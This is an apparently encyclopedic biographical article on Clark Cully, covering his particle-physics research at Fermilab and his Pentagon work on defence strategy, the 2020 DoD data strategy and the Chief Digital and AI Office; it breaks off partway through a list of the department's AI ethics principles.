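# Clark Cully: his career and his role in Pentagon data and AI policy

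## Who is Clark Cully, and how did a physicist come to write defence strategy?

Clark Cully is a physicist and former US defence official who headed policy, strategy and governance at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Department of Defense (DoD) set up the office in 2022 to speed its use of data, analytics and AI. As deputy chief digital and AI officer for policy, Cully was one of several deputies who each ran a directorate, not the office's second-in-command. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported his departure after 14 years in the Pentagon, and by 2026, according to CDAO, Kaleb Redden had the job. Cully now chairs the technology division of the business school at Indiana Wesleyan University.

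Cully came to strategy through nuclear security. After a doctorate in particle physics, he took short fellowships on weapons proliferation, joined the Pentagon in 2009 through a federal leadership programme, and spent most of the 2010s on its civilian policy staff. He worked there first on nuclear issues, then on technology and talent, and later on cyber.

Much of the public information about Clark Cully comes from Cully himself. The fullest account is Indiana Wesleyan University's *Dr. Clark Cully*, a three-page CV that presents him as a technology executive, using verbs such as "led", "founded" and "authored". CDAO's *Dr. Clark Cully*, an undated official biography, is much shorter and more restrained. Indiana Wesleyan, where he now works, has also published a faculty profile, *Clark Cully*, and a press release, *Defense Industry Veteran Clark Cully Named Tech Division Chair* (2024). The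 National Academies' *Christine Mirzayan Science and Technology Policy Graduate Fellows 2008 Winter Biographical Sketches* has an older entry on him, dated October 2011, before any of his senior posts. Fellows probably supplied their own text for it. The remaining sources are trade-press reports of his talks and physics papers, which don't depend on his descriptions of himself.

Cully has worked in several Pentagon offices. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is the civilian staff for defence strategy. The office for Defense Research and Engineering oversees the department's science and technology. The Chief Information Officer (CIO) runs information technology and, until 2022, supervised the Chief Data Officer, who oversees the department's data management. The CDAO then took over the data office. Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO in Cully's time, reported to the Deputy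 Secretary of Defense, according to the Department of Defense's *Craig Martell*.

The posts and dates below follow the CV.

| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Graduate researcher in high-energy physics | Fermilab, near Chicago |
| 2006–2007 | Adjunct teacher of astronomy | University of Phoenix, Chicago campus |
| 2008 | Science and technology policy fellow | National Academy of Sciences |
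| 2008–2009 | Nonproliferation research fellow | Department of Energy |
| 2009–2010 | Presidential Management Fellow | Defense Research and Engineering |
| 2010–2011 | Counter-insurgency adviser | NATO headquarters, Kabul |
| 2011–2012 | Defence fellow, majority staff | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| 2012–2013 | Nuclear deterrence adviser | Under Secretary for Policy |
| 2013–2014 | Chief of staff | Assistant Secretary for Global Strategic Affairs |
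| 2014–2017 | Director for leadership and organisational development | Under Secretary for Policy |
| 2017–2018 | Deputy director for National Defense Strategy | Department of Defense |
| 2018–2019 | Cyber strategy lead | Under Secretary for Policy |
| 2019–2020 | Digital modernisation lead | Chief Information Officer |
| 2020–2023 | Deputy Chief Data Officer; from 2022 deputy CDAO for policy | Department of Defense |
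| 2024– | Technology division chair | Indiana Wesleyan University |

### Looking for a heavy particle

Cully earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics at Calvin College, now Calvin University, and then a master's and a doctorate in physics at the University of Michigan. He did his doctoral research at Fermilab, the US government's particle physics laboratory. He worked there on CDF, one of the two large experiments that recorded collisions between protons and antiprotons in the Tevatron accelerator.

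Cully was searching for the W′ (pronounced "W prime"), a particle that may not exist. Many proposed extensions of the standard model, the accepted theory of particles, include it as a heavier relative of the W boson, a charged particle that carries the weak force. That force is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. In a 2007 talk to the American Physical Society, *Search for W' Production at CDF*, Cully explained that a W′ that interacts with other particles as the ordinary W does would decay prominently into a top quark and a bottom quark, two of the heavier building blocks of matter.

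Such a particle would vanish too quickly for a detector to see it, so the physicists worked backwards from what it would leave. The top quark decays almost at once into a bottom quark and an ordinary W. In the events that CDF selected, this W decayed in turn into a neutrino and either an electron or a muon, the electron's heavier cousin. The search therefore called for one electron or muon, an imbalance of energy where the unseen neutrino had escaped, and two or three jets, which are the sprays of particles that quarks produce. At least one jet had to bear the marks of a bottom quark. From the energies E and momenta **p** of these pieces, with the speed of light set to 1, the physicists could compute the mass M of whatever had produced them:

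M² = (E₁ + E₂ + …)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂ + …|²

The detector cannot measure the neutrino's momentum along the beam, so the team calculated it by requiring that the neutrino and its partner have a combined mass equal to the known mass of the W, about 80 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass; a proton is a little under one GeV.) Ordinary collisions give a broad spread of values for M, and a new particle would add a bump at its own mass.

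CDF found no bump in its data. *Search for the Production of Narrow tb Resonances* (2009) reported 1,362 events with two jets, where known physics predicted about 1,444, give or take 255, and 617 events with three jets, against a prediction of about 682, give or take 83. CDF could therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, one standard version of the W′ at any mass below 800 GeV, about ten times the mass of the ordinary W. If the particle could not decay into electrons or muons, the limit rose to 825 GeV, compared with 768 GeV in the best earlier search. *Search for Resonances Decaying to Top and Bottom Quarks*, a later CDF paper based on five times as much data, also reported no significant excess.

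Large collaborations list many names on their papers, so being listed as an author proves little about who did the work. There is better evidence of Cully's role in this search. For a detailed explanation of the analysis, the 2009 paper cites a single source, the 2008 Michigan doctoral thesis of "J.C. Cully". He had also presented an earlier round of the search, on about half the data, in the 2007 talk.

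John Curran of the news site MeriTalk, covering an online event in October 2020, called the Pentagon's deputy chief data officer "James Cully". GovCIO Media's *Open Mindedness is Key in Defense Data Strategy Implementation*, which covered the same event, uses the same name. This is the same man in the same post. Going by the initials, James is presumably his first name and Clark his second.

On his CV, Cully instead writes that he "searched for extra dimensions of space predicted by supersymmetry". This is imprecise, because supersymmetry, the idea that each known particle has an undiscovered partner, does not by itself predict extra dimensions. The 2009 paper does not mention supersymmetry. It does list extra dimensions among the theories that could produce a W′, along with a simple left-right symmetric extension of the standard model and two others. The closest link to supersymmetry is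 that the search would also have detected a charged Higgs boson, which supersymmetric theories contain. It would be fairer to say that he looked for a heavy charged particle, the discovery of which might have hinted at extra dimensions.

The CV also mentions an "early neural network-based signal search of large data sets", which fits the CDF experiment better than Cully's own published result. The W′ paper describes a search of a mass spectrum and uses no neural network, but it borrowed its event selection from CDF's search for single top quarks, which relied on them. *First Observation of Electroweak Single Top Quark Production* (2009), which Cully lists among his publications, reported that discovery. In the main sample the physicists expected roughly 190 genuine events among some 3,400, too few to find by counting. They ran several statistical classifiers, including a neural network, and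 fed the outputs of five into a further network, which improved the sensitivity by 13% over the best single method. Combined with a sixth analysis, also built on a neural network, the signal reached five standard deviations, the field's usual threshold for a discovery. Cully was therefore exposed to machine learning in physics well before the Pentagon had an AI office, though it is unclear how much of it he did himself.

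### From nuclear security to the policy staff

Cully's first step out of physics was a Mirzayan fellowship at the National Academy of Sciences in early 2008. He worked with a standing committee that the Academy formed in 1980 to apply its expertise to arms control, according to the National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*. His subject, according to the National Academies, was Cooperative Threat Reduction, the Pentagon programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His CV also lists dialogue with Russian academics on nuclear security and staff work for investigations that Congress had requested.

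Cully next worked at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. He spent 2008 and 2009 in its nonproliferation research office, where he helped to manage $200 million of laboratory research and to select and review physics proposals. This job drew on his doctorate more directly than any other he held in government.

In 2009 Cully became a Presidential Management Fellow, joining a two-year federal programme that recruited people with recent graduate degrees and trained them as future managers by moving them between offices. He worked in the Pentagon's research and engineering office and spent time in nuclear and missile defence policy. On his CV he lists "red-team" research, which means arguing an opponent's side to test a plan, for a roadmap of technology priorities. He also lists support for New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia that capped long-range nuclear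 weapons.

The dates do not quite agree. Cully ends the fellowship in 2010, but the National Academies still had him as a fellow in October 2011, back from Afghanistan and on assignment to the Senate. Either the sketch was out of date or the fellowship ran on through both postings. The second reading would explain why Indiana Wesleyan University counts his service in the Secretary of Defense's office from 2009 without a break, and it means that the "14 years at the Pentagon" of later biographies take in roughly two years spent elsewhere. (In 2020 he told the audience at the event that Curran covered that he had been crafting technology strategies at the department for 12 years, which would go back to 2008 and the Academy.)

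Cully's sharpest change of direction came in 2010 and 2011, when he worked in Kabul at the headquarters of the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan. He describes himself as an on-site counter-insurgency adviser to General David Petraeus, who then commanded the mission. He lists a NATO strategy on family and gender issues and research on the use of reconstruction money among his work there. The Academies' sketch and the official biography both confirm the tour, but neither mentions Petraeus. A headquarters of that size had many advisers, so it is unclear how closely the two men worked together.

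He spent a year on the majority's defence staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts the bills that fund the government. He worked on missiles, vehicles and health technology, and says he oversaw $30 billion in purchases and identified $2.5 billion in savings. He is the only source for those sums and for most of the dollar figures on his CV, but there is other evidence for the posting. It gave him experience that few physicists have of the process that decides which programmes get money.

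In 2012 he returned to the policy staff as an adviser on nuclear deterrence. He worked on arms control talks and on modernising command and control, the systems through which leaders give orders to nuclear forces. A year later he was chief of staff to the Assistant Secretary for Global Strategic Affairs, whose office handled cyber, space and nuclear policy. This was a management job that covered hiring, budgets, and relations with Congress and the press. Cully says he also "executed" the largest review ever of the nuclear enterprise, and that it led to $8 billion in funding. A chief of staff might well coordinate such a review, but more senior officials would have made the decisions.

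From 2014 to 2017 he ran leadership and organisational development for the policy staff, which probably mattered more to what followed than his nuclear work did. He taught strategic planning, red-teaming and human-centred design, a method that starts from the needs of a product's users. He also followed how trends in talent and technology affected national security. He then worked on those two subjects in the National Defense Strategy.

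### The 2018 strategies and the 5G strategy

The National Defense Strategy sets out the Secretary of Defense's priorities for the department. The edition Jim Mattis issued in January 2018 put long-term competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. In the public summary, Mattis listed AI, autonomy, advanced computing and big-data analytics among the technologies that would change war, and warned that rivals could also get much of this from the commercial market. He promised broad investment in military uses of AI and machine learning, and asked for a workforce with more data scientists and programmers. When the Pentagon published its first department-wide data strategy in 2020, the CIO, Dana Deasy, presented it as a response to the 2018 instruction to be "more lethal, efficient, and interoperable with partners", according to Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy*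 (2020).

On his CV, Cully says he wrote the 2018 strategy's sections on technology and talent. The claim is limited and credible. CDAO and Indiana Wesleyan University both credit him with "portions" of the strategy, though all three accounts may come from Cully himself. He certainly did not work alone. According to CDAO, Redden, his eventual successor there, had been chief of staff for the strategy process, and an effort with its own chief of staff would have had many drafters.

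Accounts differ on how much of the 2018 DoD Cyber Strategy Cully wrote. The strategy, released that September, set out how the military would operate in computer networks. Its best-known idea is to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. It also committed the department to using automation and large-scale data analysis to spot intrusions, and to buying more commercial tools. CDAO writes that Cully "authored portions of 2018 National Defense Strategy, the 2018 DoD Cyber Strategy" and the Cyber Posture Review, which most naturally means that he wrote portions of all three. Indiana Wesleyan University applies "portions" only to the National Defense Strategy and credits him with the whole Cyber Strategy. Cully's CV makes a claim between these two, that he "authored" the strategy's "assertive approach to cyber warfare".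 That approach would be the central part of the document, and such a major change needed the agreement of military commanders and the Secretary. He may have drafted the language, but it is much less likely that the policy was his.

The strategy set the aims, and Congress had ordered the Cyber Posture Review to find out whether the department had the people, equipment and authority to carry out its cyber missions. The full text of the review is classified, so outsiders cannot check what it contains on technology. Cully says that he led the review and that it supported the "reprogramming" of $4 billion, meaning its transfer from one purpose to another. CDAO again describes him as an author of portions of the review. Both descriptions can be true, since a leader seldom writes all of a review.

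Cully also writes that during that period he "organized" the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body of lawmakers, officials and outside experts that Congress created in 2018 to propose a national approach to cyber defence. This may overstate his role, since the commission had its own chairmen and staff. He probably arranged the Pentagon's side of it.

The Pentagon wanted fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks for its own bases and forces, but also feared the technology because Chinese firms were strong suppliers of the equipment. The public version of its 5G strategy, dated May 2020, called for promoting the technology, addressing its weaknesses, shaping international standards and working with allies. Both his CV and Indiana Wesleyan University name Cully as the strategy's writer, while CDAO says only that he managed programmes on 5G technology. He places the writing in his cyber job of 2018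 and 2019, but by May 2020 he had been on the CIO's staff for at least some months, so others may have contributed a good deal to the published text.

Cully can safely be described as a staff drafter on all four documents, with a leading part in the cyber work if his own account is right. Pentagon strategies appear under the names of secretaries and their deputies, and drafters rarely get public credit, so such claims are hard to confirm or disprove.

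He has at least said publicly how he thinks such drafting should be done. At the 2020 event he said that technology problems "often masquerade as people or organizational problems", as Curran reported, and that the first step is to make sure one is solving the right problem. He complained of an "academic priesthood" on technology issues. According to GovCIO Media, he said that experienced people with firm opinions miss things that turn up along the way, and gave as examples nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, the two fields he had worked in longest. He also put unusual weight on storytelling because, in his view, a strategy has to move people to act before they can see the disruption coming. The gap he most wanted it to bridge was between scientists and the senior leaders who act on their advice.

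## What did he do as the Pentagon's deputy chief data officer?

In 2019 Cully left cyber policy to work on digital modernisation for Dana Deasy, the CIO. The Department of Defense's *DOD's chief data officer aims to deliver data reform* lists the programme's five parts as cloud computing, AI, cybersecurity, data management, and command, control and communications. Cully writes on his CV, the only detailed account of this job, that he led the implementation of cloud, cybersecurity and AI modernisation, devised performance measures for the department's $50 billion IT budget, and managed strategy and technology scouting for the CIO. Data management soon became his main work.

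The Pentagon's first chief data officer (CDO), Michael Conlin, took the job in 2018 and worked under the chief management officer. The defence act for 2020 moved the role to the CIO's office, and Deasy began an "urgent" search for a new CDO, according to FedScoop's *Dave Spirk named DOD chief data officer*. He chose David Spirk, a former Marine and the first chief data officer of Special Operations Command. Spirk was due to start on 22 June 2020, according to Defense News' *Pentagon names new chief data officer* (2020). Cully became his deputy that year.

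On his CV, Cully says he "founded" the data office. CDAO credits him with leading its "stand-up", while BigMarker's *David Spirk*, a speaker biography, says Spirk took on that task. Both men could have done this in a small new team, but "founded" overstates Cully's part because Congress moved the function and Deasy picked its head. Cully was more modest in May 2021, when he told an online panel that the office was "still in the messy startup phase", according to Carahsoft's *Chief Data Officers Digital Roundtable*.

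### Why AI depends on data that people can find

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. To train one to recognise vehicles in drone footage, engineers need many images in which someone has already marked the vehicles. A military collects plenty of raw data, but its services and offices bought their computer systems separately and for their own purposes. An engineer in one office may not know that another office has useful data, may not have permission to use it, or may not understand its column headings. In August 2020, Deasy said that good, secure data would help the department develop AI, as Vergun (2020) reported in *DOD Leaders Provide Digital Modernization Updates*.

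The Department of Defense responded with its *DoD Data Strategy*, which officials cleared for publication on 30 September 2020 and released in October. In it, they admitted that commanders and other decision-makers could not count on getting important data in real time and in usable form. Too often, people had to transfer data between systems that could not exchange it directly, which added delay and error. The department also had too few people with data skills. It said it wanted to become "data-centric", which means treating data as a lasting asset, separate from the program that holds it, and to use that data "at speed and scale".

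The strategy had eight guiding principles:

- Data is a strategic asset, like weapons or personnel.
- Responsibility for data is shared. Stewards set the rules for a body of data, custodians enforce them, and functional managers look after its quality from day to day.
- Ethics comes first in plans to collect, use and share data.
- Systems should collect data electronically at the moment of its creation, and keep a record of where it came from.
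- Authorised users across the department should have access by default. The strategy called this a shift from the "need to know" to the "responsibility to provide".
- Training data for AI, and the models built from it, need their own rules, because they will become some of the department's most valuable digital assets.
- Data should suit its intended use, with as little unintended bias as possible.
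- New IT systems should have compliance with data policy built in, and those that fail could lose funding or permission to operate.

For its ethics principle, the department cited the Secretary of Defense's February 2020 AI guidance and made its data officers responsible for a culture of ethical use, supported by oversight. To judge its progress, the department listed 34 objectives under its seven technical goals, but none of them measures ethical conduct.

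The goals describe what people who need data should be able to do with it. An application programming interface (API), mentioned in the second row, is a defined way for one program to request data from another.

| Goal | What it means | One of the department's signs of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can locate the data | A catalogue lists every data source |
| Accessible | Users can retrieve it | Standard, documented APIs provide it |
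| Understandable | Users can find out what it describes and in what context | A common dictionary defines the terms |
| Linked | Users can connect related records | Each item has a globally unique identifier |
| Trustworthy | Users can rely on it for decisions | A record of its origin stays attached to it |
| Interoperable | Producers and users represent and understand it the same way | All systems, including those of allies, have exchange specifications |
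| Secure | Unauthorised people cannot use or alter it | Auditors can trace all access and use |

An invented example shows what can go wrong when just one goal is unmet. An analyst wants to train a model to predict when helicopter gearboxes will fail. Squadrons log each aircraft's flight hours and when they fit a gearbox, but not which gearbox. The repair depot logs each failure by the gearbox's serial number and the aircraft it came off. The analyst can find, open and understand both sets of records, but they are not *linked*. A gearbox that flew 600 hours on one helicopter and 300 on another before it broke would seem to have lasted only 300 hours. Mechanics who relied on a model trained on many such records would replace good gearboxes far too early.

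The department chose three areas to work on first: joint operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace; information for senior leaders; and business analytics, such as budgets and supplies. GovCIO Media reported in October 2020 that Cully had described the first, which the Pentagon calls Joint All-Domain Command and Control, as "perhaps" the data office's top priority. Its aim was to connect any sensor to any unit that could act on what the sensor detected. Vergun (2021) reported in *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy* that Spirk was working with the finance office on a dashboard that graded data green, yellow or red for completeness and consistency.

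It is hard to say how much of the strategy is Cully's. He led its "development" according to CDAO's biography and "authored" it according to his CV. Someone can lead a document's development by organising meetings, settling objections and editing other people's drafts, without writing the text. Munoz reported in *Pentagon moving out on data management initiatives, says CIO Deasy* that the strategy was already "imminent" at the end of July, barely five weeks after Spirk was due to arrive. That timing supports a large role for the CIO's existing staff. However, an official article on Joint Base San Antonio's website credits Spirk's office, the military departments, the combatant commands and other data leaders with crafting it together. It is plausible that Cully led the work, but if he meant to claim sole authorship, nothing outside his CV supports it.

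### The five data decrees

The strategy had no deadlines for its 34 objectives. It left the detail to implementation plans, which each service, command and agency was to write for itself. On 5 May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the new Deputy Secretary of Defense, added a shorter and blunter set of instructions in a three-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). Her five "DoD Data Decrees" amounted to this:

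1. Share data, and secure the rights to use it, as widely as possible, since all of it is a resource for the whole department.
2. List data in a shared catalogue, along with common specifications for connecting to it.
3. Provide it through automated interfaces that outside systems can read, using industry-standard technology that no single company owns.
4. Store it so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
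5. Follow the best industry practice on access, encryption, monitoring and protection.

Most of the decrees turn a goal of the strategy into an instruction. The second decree, for example, covers visibility, and the third covers accessibility and interoperability. The fourth addresses an old problem in defence contracting, where the military owns a system but needs the original supplier's help to get its own data out.

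Hicks also gave the chief data officer access to all of the department's data, a role in settling disputes over data sharing, and oversight of the strategy. She named the Advana platform as the single authoritative source of data and analysis for the most senior officials. Anyone who wanted to use a different platform needed approval from both the chief data officer and their own organisation's data officer. She set deadlines for follow-up reports, including a review of data platforms by 1 September and a study of the department's data talent by 1 October.

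The first report, due on 1 July, was to assess whether the chief data officer should become independent of the CIO. Spirk mentioned this to the Defense Writers Group (2022), a forum for defence reporters, while explaining why he welcomed the plan to fold his office into the new CDAO. He also said that "we" had worked with Hicks on the memo. Cully also used "we" at the roundtable, where he said his office was proud of the decrees, but neither his CV nor CDAO credits him personally with writing them.

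### Cully's case against a single system

Cully gave his fullest public account of the strategy at that roundtable. The Pentagon released the memo on 10 May (Munoz, 2021), and Cully said the decrees had come out "a couple days ago", so he was probably speaking that week or the next.

The moderator asked how the department would make sure it had the authority and resources to carry out its plans. Cully talked mostly about persuasion, saying that one can "only lead at the speed of trust" and that the department did not need more top-down guidance or a one-size-fits-all architecture. He preferred a "federated" approach built on open data standards, with commercial ones wherever possible. In this approach, each organisation keeps its own systems but lists its data in a common catalogue and lets others retrieve it through standard interfaces, and the centre sets only the rules for connecting.

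This approach makes sense because a submarine crew, a hospital and a payroll office need different systems, and the people who produce data usually know its flaws best. The Department of Defense had also conceded in the strategy that fixing many of its old systems would not be worth the money. Spirk took a similar position in March 2021, when he contrasted an open architecture with a list of standards for everyone to obey, so this was the office's view and not Cully's alone. But trust may not be enough to get an office to clean up and publish its data, because that office bears the expense and the security risk while most of the benefit goes to others.

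Cully also had a second mechanism in mind, which was more top-down than his talk of trust suggests. Hicks had begun to use live data for decisions about running the department, instead of slides that had passed through many hands. Cully explained that once leaders ask a question of the data, staff have to find the authoritative source, improve its quality and make it accessible on a common platform. Leaders of smaller organisations then want the same for their own decisions. He called this a "virtuous cycle" and said it was already under way, but gave no figures.

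Cully said the United States, unlike the authoritarian regimes it faces, should build data systems that support "mission command", the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to achieve it. Decision aids, he said, should "serve the human judgment of those who are forward". His argument, which was more about military advantage than ethics, was that people at the front who can decide for themselves act faster than an enemy who has to wait for orders. Such systems need storage and computing power close to the fighting, on equipment that works when the enemy is jamming the network. Cully hoped to deliver results "in the next year or two" and wanted the military to treat data "more like ammunition", with the same priority as any other part of a weapon system. The strategy already used similar language, instructing leaders to treat data as a weapon system.

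Later that May, at a conference sponsored by the software company Informatica, Cully said that people who were "fluent in using data" would go on to lead the department, Mitchell reports in *Those who are 'data fluent' will be future leaders of DOD*. The department was planning a broad programme of data training and education that year. Cully thought success would depend more on people than on the latest technology, and warned that recruiting and retraining them would take "a lot of time". This view fitted his background, as he had spent three years running leadership development for the policy staff.

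In an October 2020 talk on framing problems and telling stories, he also applied his advice on framing to AI. According to Curran, he said that the sooner a team defines the core issue, the sooner it may make progress. He recommended humility as the "antidote" to rigid thinking, and joked that challenging the experts could be "like starting a theological war". As deputy of the new Defense Data Council, where data officers from across the department met, he wanted to hear from academia, industry and other agencies before settling on best practice. This is sensible advice for a small office with little power over the organisations it has to influence, but it helps less when those organisations listen and don't change what they do.

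### The Defense Innovation Board's criticism

In January 2024 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense chaired by Michael Bloomberg, published a harsh assessment titled *Building a DoD Data Economy*. The board and its staff had consulted almost 100 data leaders in the department over 90 days, along with companies and universities. They concluded that past data strategies and the decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize and scale" because of "unfocused implementation", and that the department "does not need more data strategies".

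The board's complaints closely match the goals of 2020. Too many systems near the front still lacked APIs. The postal service was sometimes still the fastest and most reliable way to move large amounts of data, and staff combined data from different networks by copying it onto hard drives or even DVDs. One naval architect told the board that most results from ship-model tests before the 1990s existed only in inaccessible paper archives. Cully's hopes for the workforce had not come true either. The board found that leaders lacked a basic understanding of data, and some staff told it they could not install common programming tools on their work computers.

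The evidence is mainly interviews, many of them anonymous, so it is a more reliable guide to what frustrated people than to how many offices had complied with the decrees. The board did credit the decrees with speeding up the centralisation of data management, but noted that Hicks took more than two years after issuing them to begin regular data-driven reviews of her senior staff.

The board partly agreed with Cully on federation. Like him, it rejected a single data standard for the whole department, because one standard would not suit so many different needs. It blamed some of the department's problems on the slow and uneven adoption of federated governance. But it thought the department also needed a "unified, scalable" approach to data access, more detailed technical instructions, and a full-time leader with clear authority. It also wanted Congress to write data rights into defence contracts,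 since suppliers often lost revenue when systems were open. Cully had relied on trust, common standards and demand from senior leaders, and had said little about contracts or penalties.

The board's findings weaken Cully's 2021 claim that the collaborative model had "already borne fruit" after about six months. He made his case more than two and a half years before the study came out, so he was not replying to the board's criticism. The study is also not a judgment of him, because by then the CDAO had absorbed the data office and hundreds of officials had shared responsibility for carrying out the decrees.

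The Pentagon has since kept the federated design and added more enforcement. In January 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered the CDAO to "enforce" the decrees and gave its organisations 30 days to hand over their current data catalogues (Department of War, 2026). Anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data must now justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. The current chief data officer's duties include a "federated data architecture" and "enforcing data decrees" (Department of War, *Gavin Kliger*). The 2020 strategy had called for data stewards, and *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps designated the officers who will appoint its stewards in December 2026.

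## What was his job at the Chief Digital and AI Office?

The data office that Spirk and Cully ran under the CIO lasted less than two years. In December 2021 Hicks announced that the new CDAO would absorb it, along with the Pentagon's main AI centre. Cully became the new office's head of policy in March 2022.

### How the Pentagon merged its data and AI offices

At the Defense Writers Group's *Cyber Media Forum* (2022), held that January, Spirk told reporters how Hicks had reached her decision. She had ordered the study of the chief data officer's independence in her data decrees memo, and it also considered whether to combine the data offices that had grown up within the Secretary's staff. Spirk's office did the study and briefed her on it. Hicks did some research of her own and had several well-known companies review the study and propose a structure. A few months later she called Spirk,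 the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the director of the Defense Digital Service, one at a time, to tell them that she had chosen a merger.

Spirk said that the offices would move faster under one leader with a single vision. That leader would be a principal staff assistant, a senior official who answers directly to the Secretary or the deputy, which would make him a peer of the officials whose data he needed. When asked about red tape, Spirk said the merger would remove some of it. He could hardly have disagreed with his superior's decision in public, but he had led the data office and knew how little power it had.

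Hicks founded the office with a short memo on 8 December 2021. She set 1 February 2022 as the date for it to start work and 1 June as the target for full operation. The first memo covered three existing bodies. She added a fourth, Advana, on the opening day, in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The four did quite different things:

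- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from 2018, developed AI tools and helped the armed services to adopt them.
- The Defense Digital Service sent small teams of software specialists to fix urgent technical problems.
- The Office of the Chief Data Officer made the rules for managing and sharing data.
- Advana, a data platform that began in the Comptroller's office, helped the department to audit its accounts and later supplied data and dashboards for many other purposes.

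The new office inherited the data office's right to access all DoD data and the AI centre's authority to buy technology. Its head could also request waivers from departmental rules that hindered its work. But Hicks could not complete the merger by memo, because the defence act for 2020 required the chief data officer to report through the CIO. She therefore moved that officer's staff to the CDAO, left him formally under the CIO, and told the CDAO to draft a change in the law.

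The defence reporter Colin Demarest wrote that the office reached full operation on schedule, although it was due to keep transferring staff and money until October. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the office reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the department put it under the research and engineering office.

Cully writes on his CV that he led the data office's merger into "a $500M/yr business unit". The CDAO credited him with less in its farewell message, which appears in OrangeSlices AI's *DoD CDAO directorate lead for policy departs*, saying that he "helped establish the beginning of CDAO" as deputy chief data officer. Hicks had given the overall plan to one of her advisers, James Mitre, but Cully may well have led the data office's side of the merger.

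### One of five directorate heads

The Pentagon announced the CDAO's first appointments in March 2022, when CIO John Sherman was also the office's acting head. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon names Navy's Palmieri as deputy for new digital and AI office* (2022) lists Margaret Palmieri as deputy CDAO, the second-in-command, and Cully as "deputy CDAO for policy". According to DefenseScoop, a defence official later called Palmieri the office's first "Principal Deputy".

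In late April the Pentagon named Craig Martell as the office's permanent head. He had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and taught the subject at the Naval Postgraduate School, but had never worked in the Pentagon. The Pentagon named the rest of the leadership on 1 June, by which time Cully's title had changed to deputy CDAO for "Policy, Strategy and Governance".

| Level | Official | Responsibility |
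|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | Craig Martell | Chief Digital and AI Officer |
| Second-in-command | Margaret Palmieri | Deputy CDAO |
| Directorate head | **Clark Cully** | **Policy, strategy and governance** |
| Directorate head | Sharothi Pikar | Acquisition |
| Directorate head | Greg Little | Enterprise platforms and business optimisation |
| Directorate head | Joe Larson | Algorithmic warfare |
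| Directorate head | Katie Savage | Digital services |
| Other senior staff | Dan Folliard | Chief operating officer |
| Other senior staff | Bill Streilein | Chief technology officer |
| Other senior staff | Jane Pinelis | Chief of AI assurance |

The longer title seems to have been little used. The CDAO called Cully its "Directorate lead for Policy" when he left, and its official biography of him has the heading "DCDAO for Policy". The text below the heading still lists his current role as deputy chief data officer, which helps explain why it contains almost nothing about his work in the new post.

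### What the post covered

The best description of the job is in *John D. Turner*, CDAO's biography of the official who filled the post temporarily after Cully. It describes the job under Turner, not what Cully did. Turner had four main duties: setting up federated data governance across the department, shaping the strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI, working with allies on digital change, and overseeing the department's approach to putting its AI ethical principles into practice. CDAO's farewell to Cully mentioned strategy, governance and international engagement, which match all of these duties except the one on AI ethics.

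Data governance means deciding who is responsible for which data, what standards apply, and who settles disputes. It continued Cully's previous work. Senior representatives from across the department met in a CDAO Council to coordinate governance.

The work with allies was narrower than Turner's biography suggests. The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) sets out how Hicks divided the work among senior officials when the office opened. The Under Secretary for Policy, on whose staff Cully had once worked, led on technology policy in that staff's existing talks with other countries. The acquisition office led on major technology sharing. The CDAO led on helping allies to prepare for AI, adopt it and use data responsibly. It did so partly through a council of chief data officers from the Five Eyes countries (the United States,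 Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and through the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 nations. Cully's CV lists talks to a Five Eyes data forum and to the partnership.

Within the Pentagon, the CIO kept control of cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity. The research and engineering office led AI policy for early research and prototypes, and the CDAO took over once a prototype was ready for operational trials. The personnel office led on talent, which is hard to reconcile with Cully's claim to have "led DoD digital talent management". Hicks had asked the CDAO only to advocate for the digital workforce until it worked out a larger role. By March 2023 it had helped the CIO's office define ten data and AI job roles and was designing a corps of digital specialists, according to Martell's written testimony to Congress, the CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023). Cully may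 have led some of this work, but he did not lead talent management for the whole department.

He also writes that he "implemented" an enterprise data platform, presumably Advana. Spirk credited Advana to the Comptroller's office and to Greg Little, who directed it there and later ran platforms at the CDAO. Cully's office had helped turn it into a platform for the whole department, a smaller achievement than building it. By the time of Martell's testimony, Advana drew on more than 390 data sources and had over 31,000 users.

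The evidence is much stronger for Cully's claim that he established data and AI teams in the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. In mid-2021 Hicks approved a plan to give each of the 11 commands a team of one government civilian and four contractors. In January 2022 Spirk said that Cully, whom he called his principal deputy, had already visited eight commands with colleagues from the data office and the AI centre. They spent two days at each, asking which decisions its leaders wanted to make and leaving the choice of software for later. Cully did this groundwork before he took the policy post. The CDAO took over the programme, and Martell testified that the teams had built applications for personnel, logistics and financial management.

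### Responsible AI and its limits

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, two years before the CDAO opened. They apply to AI in offices as well as in combat, and in outline they require the following:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
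- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources, design and methods are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
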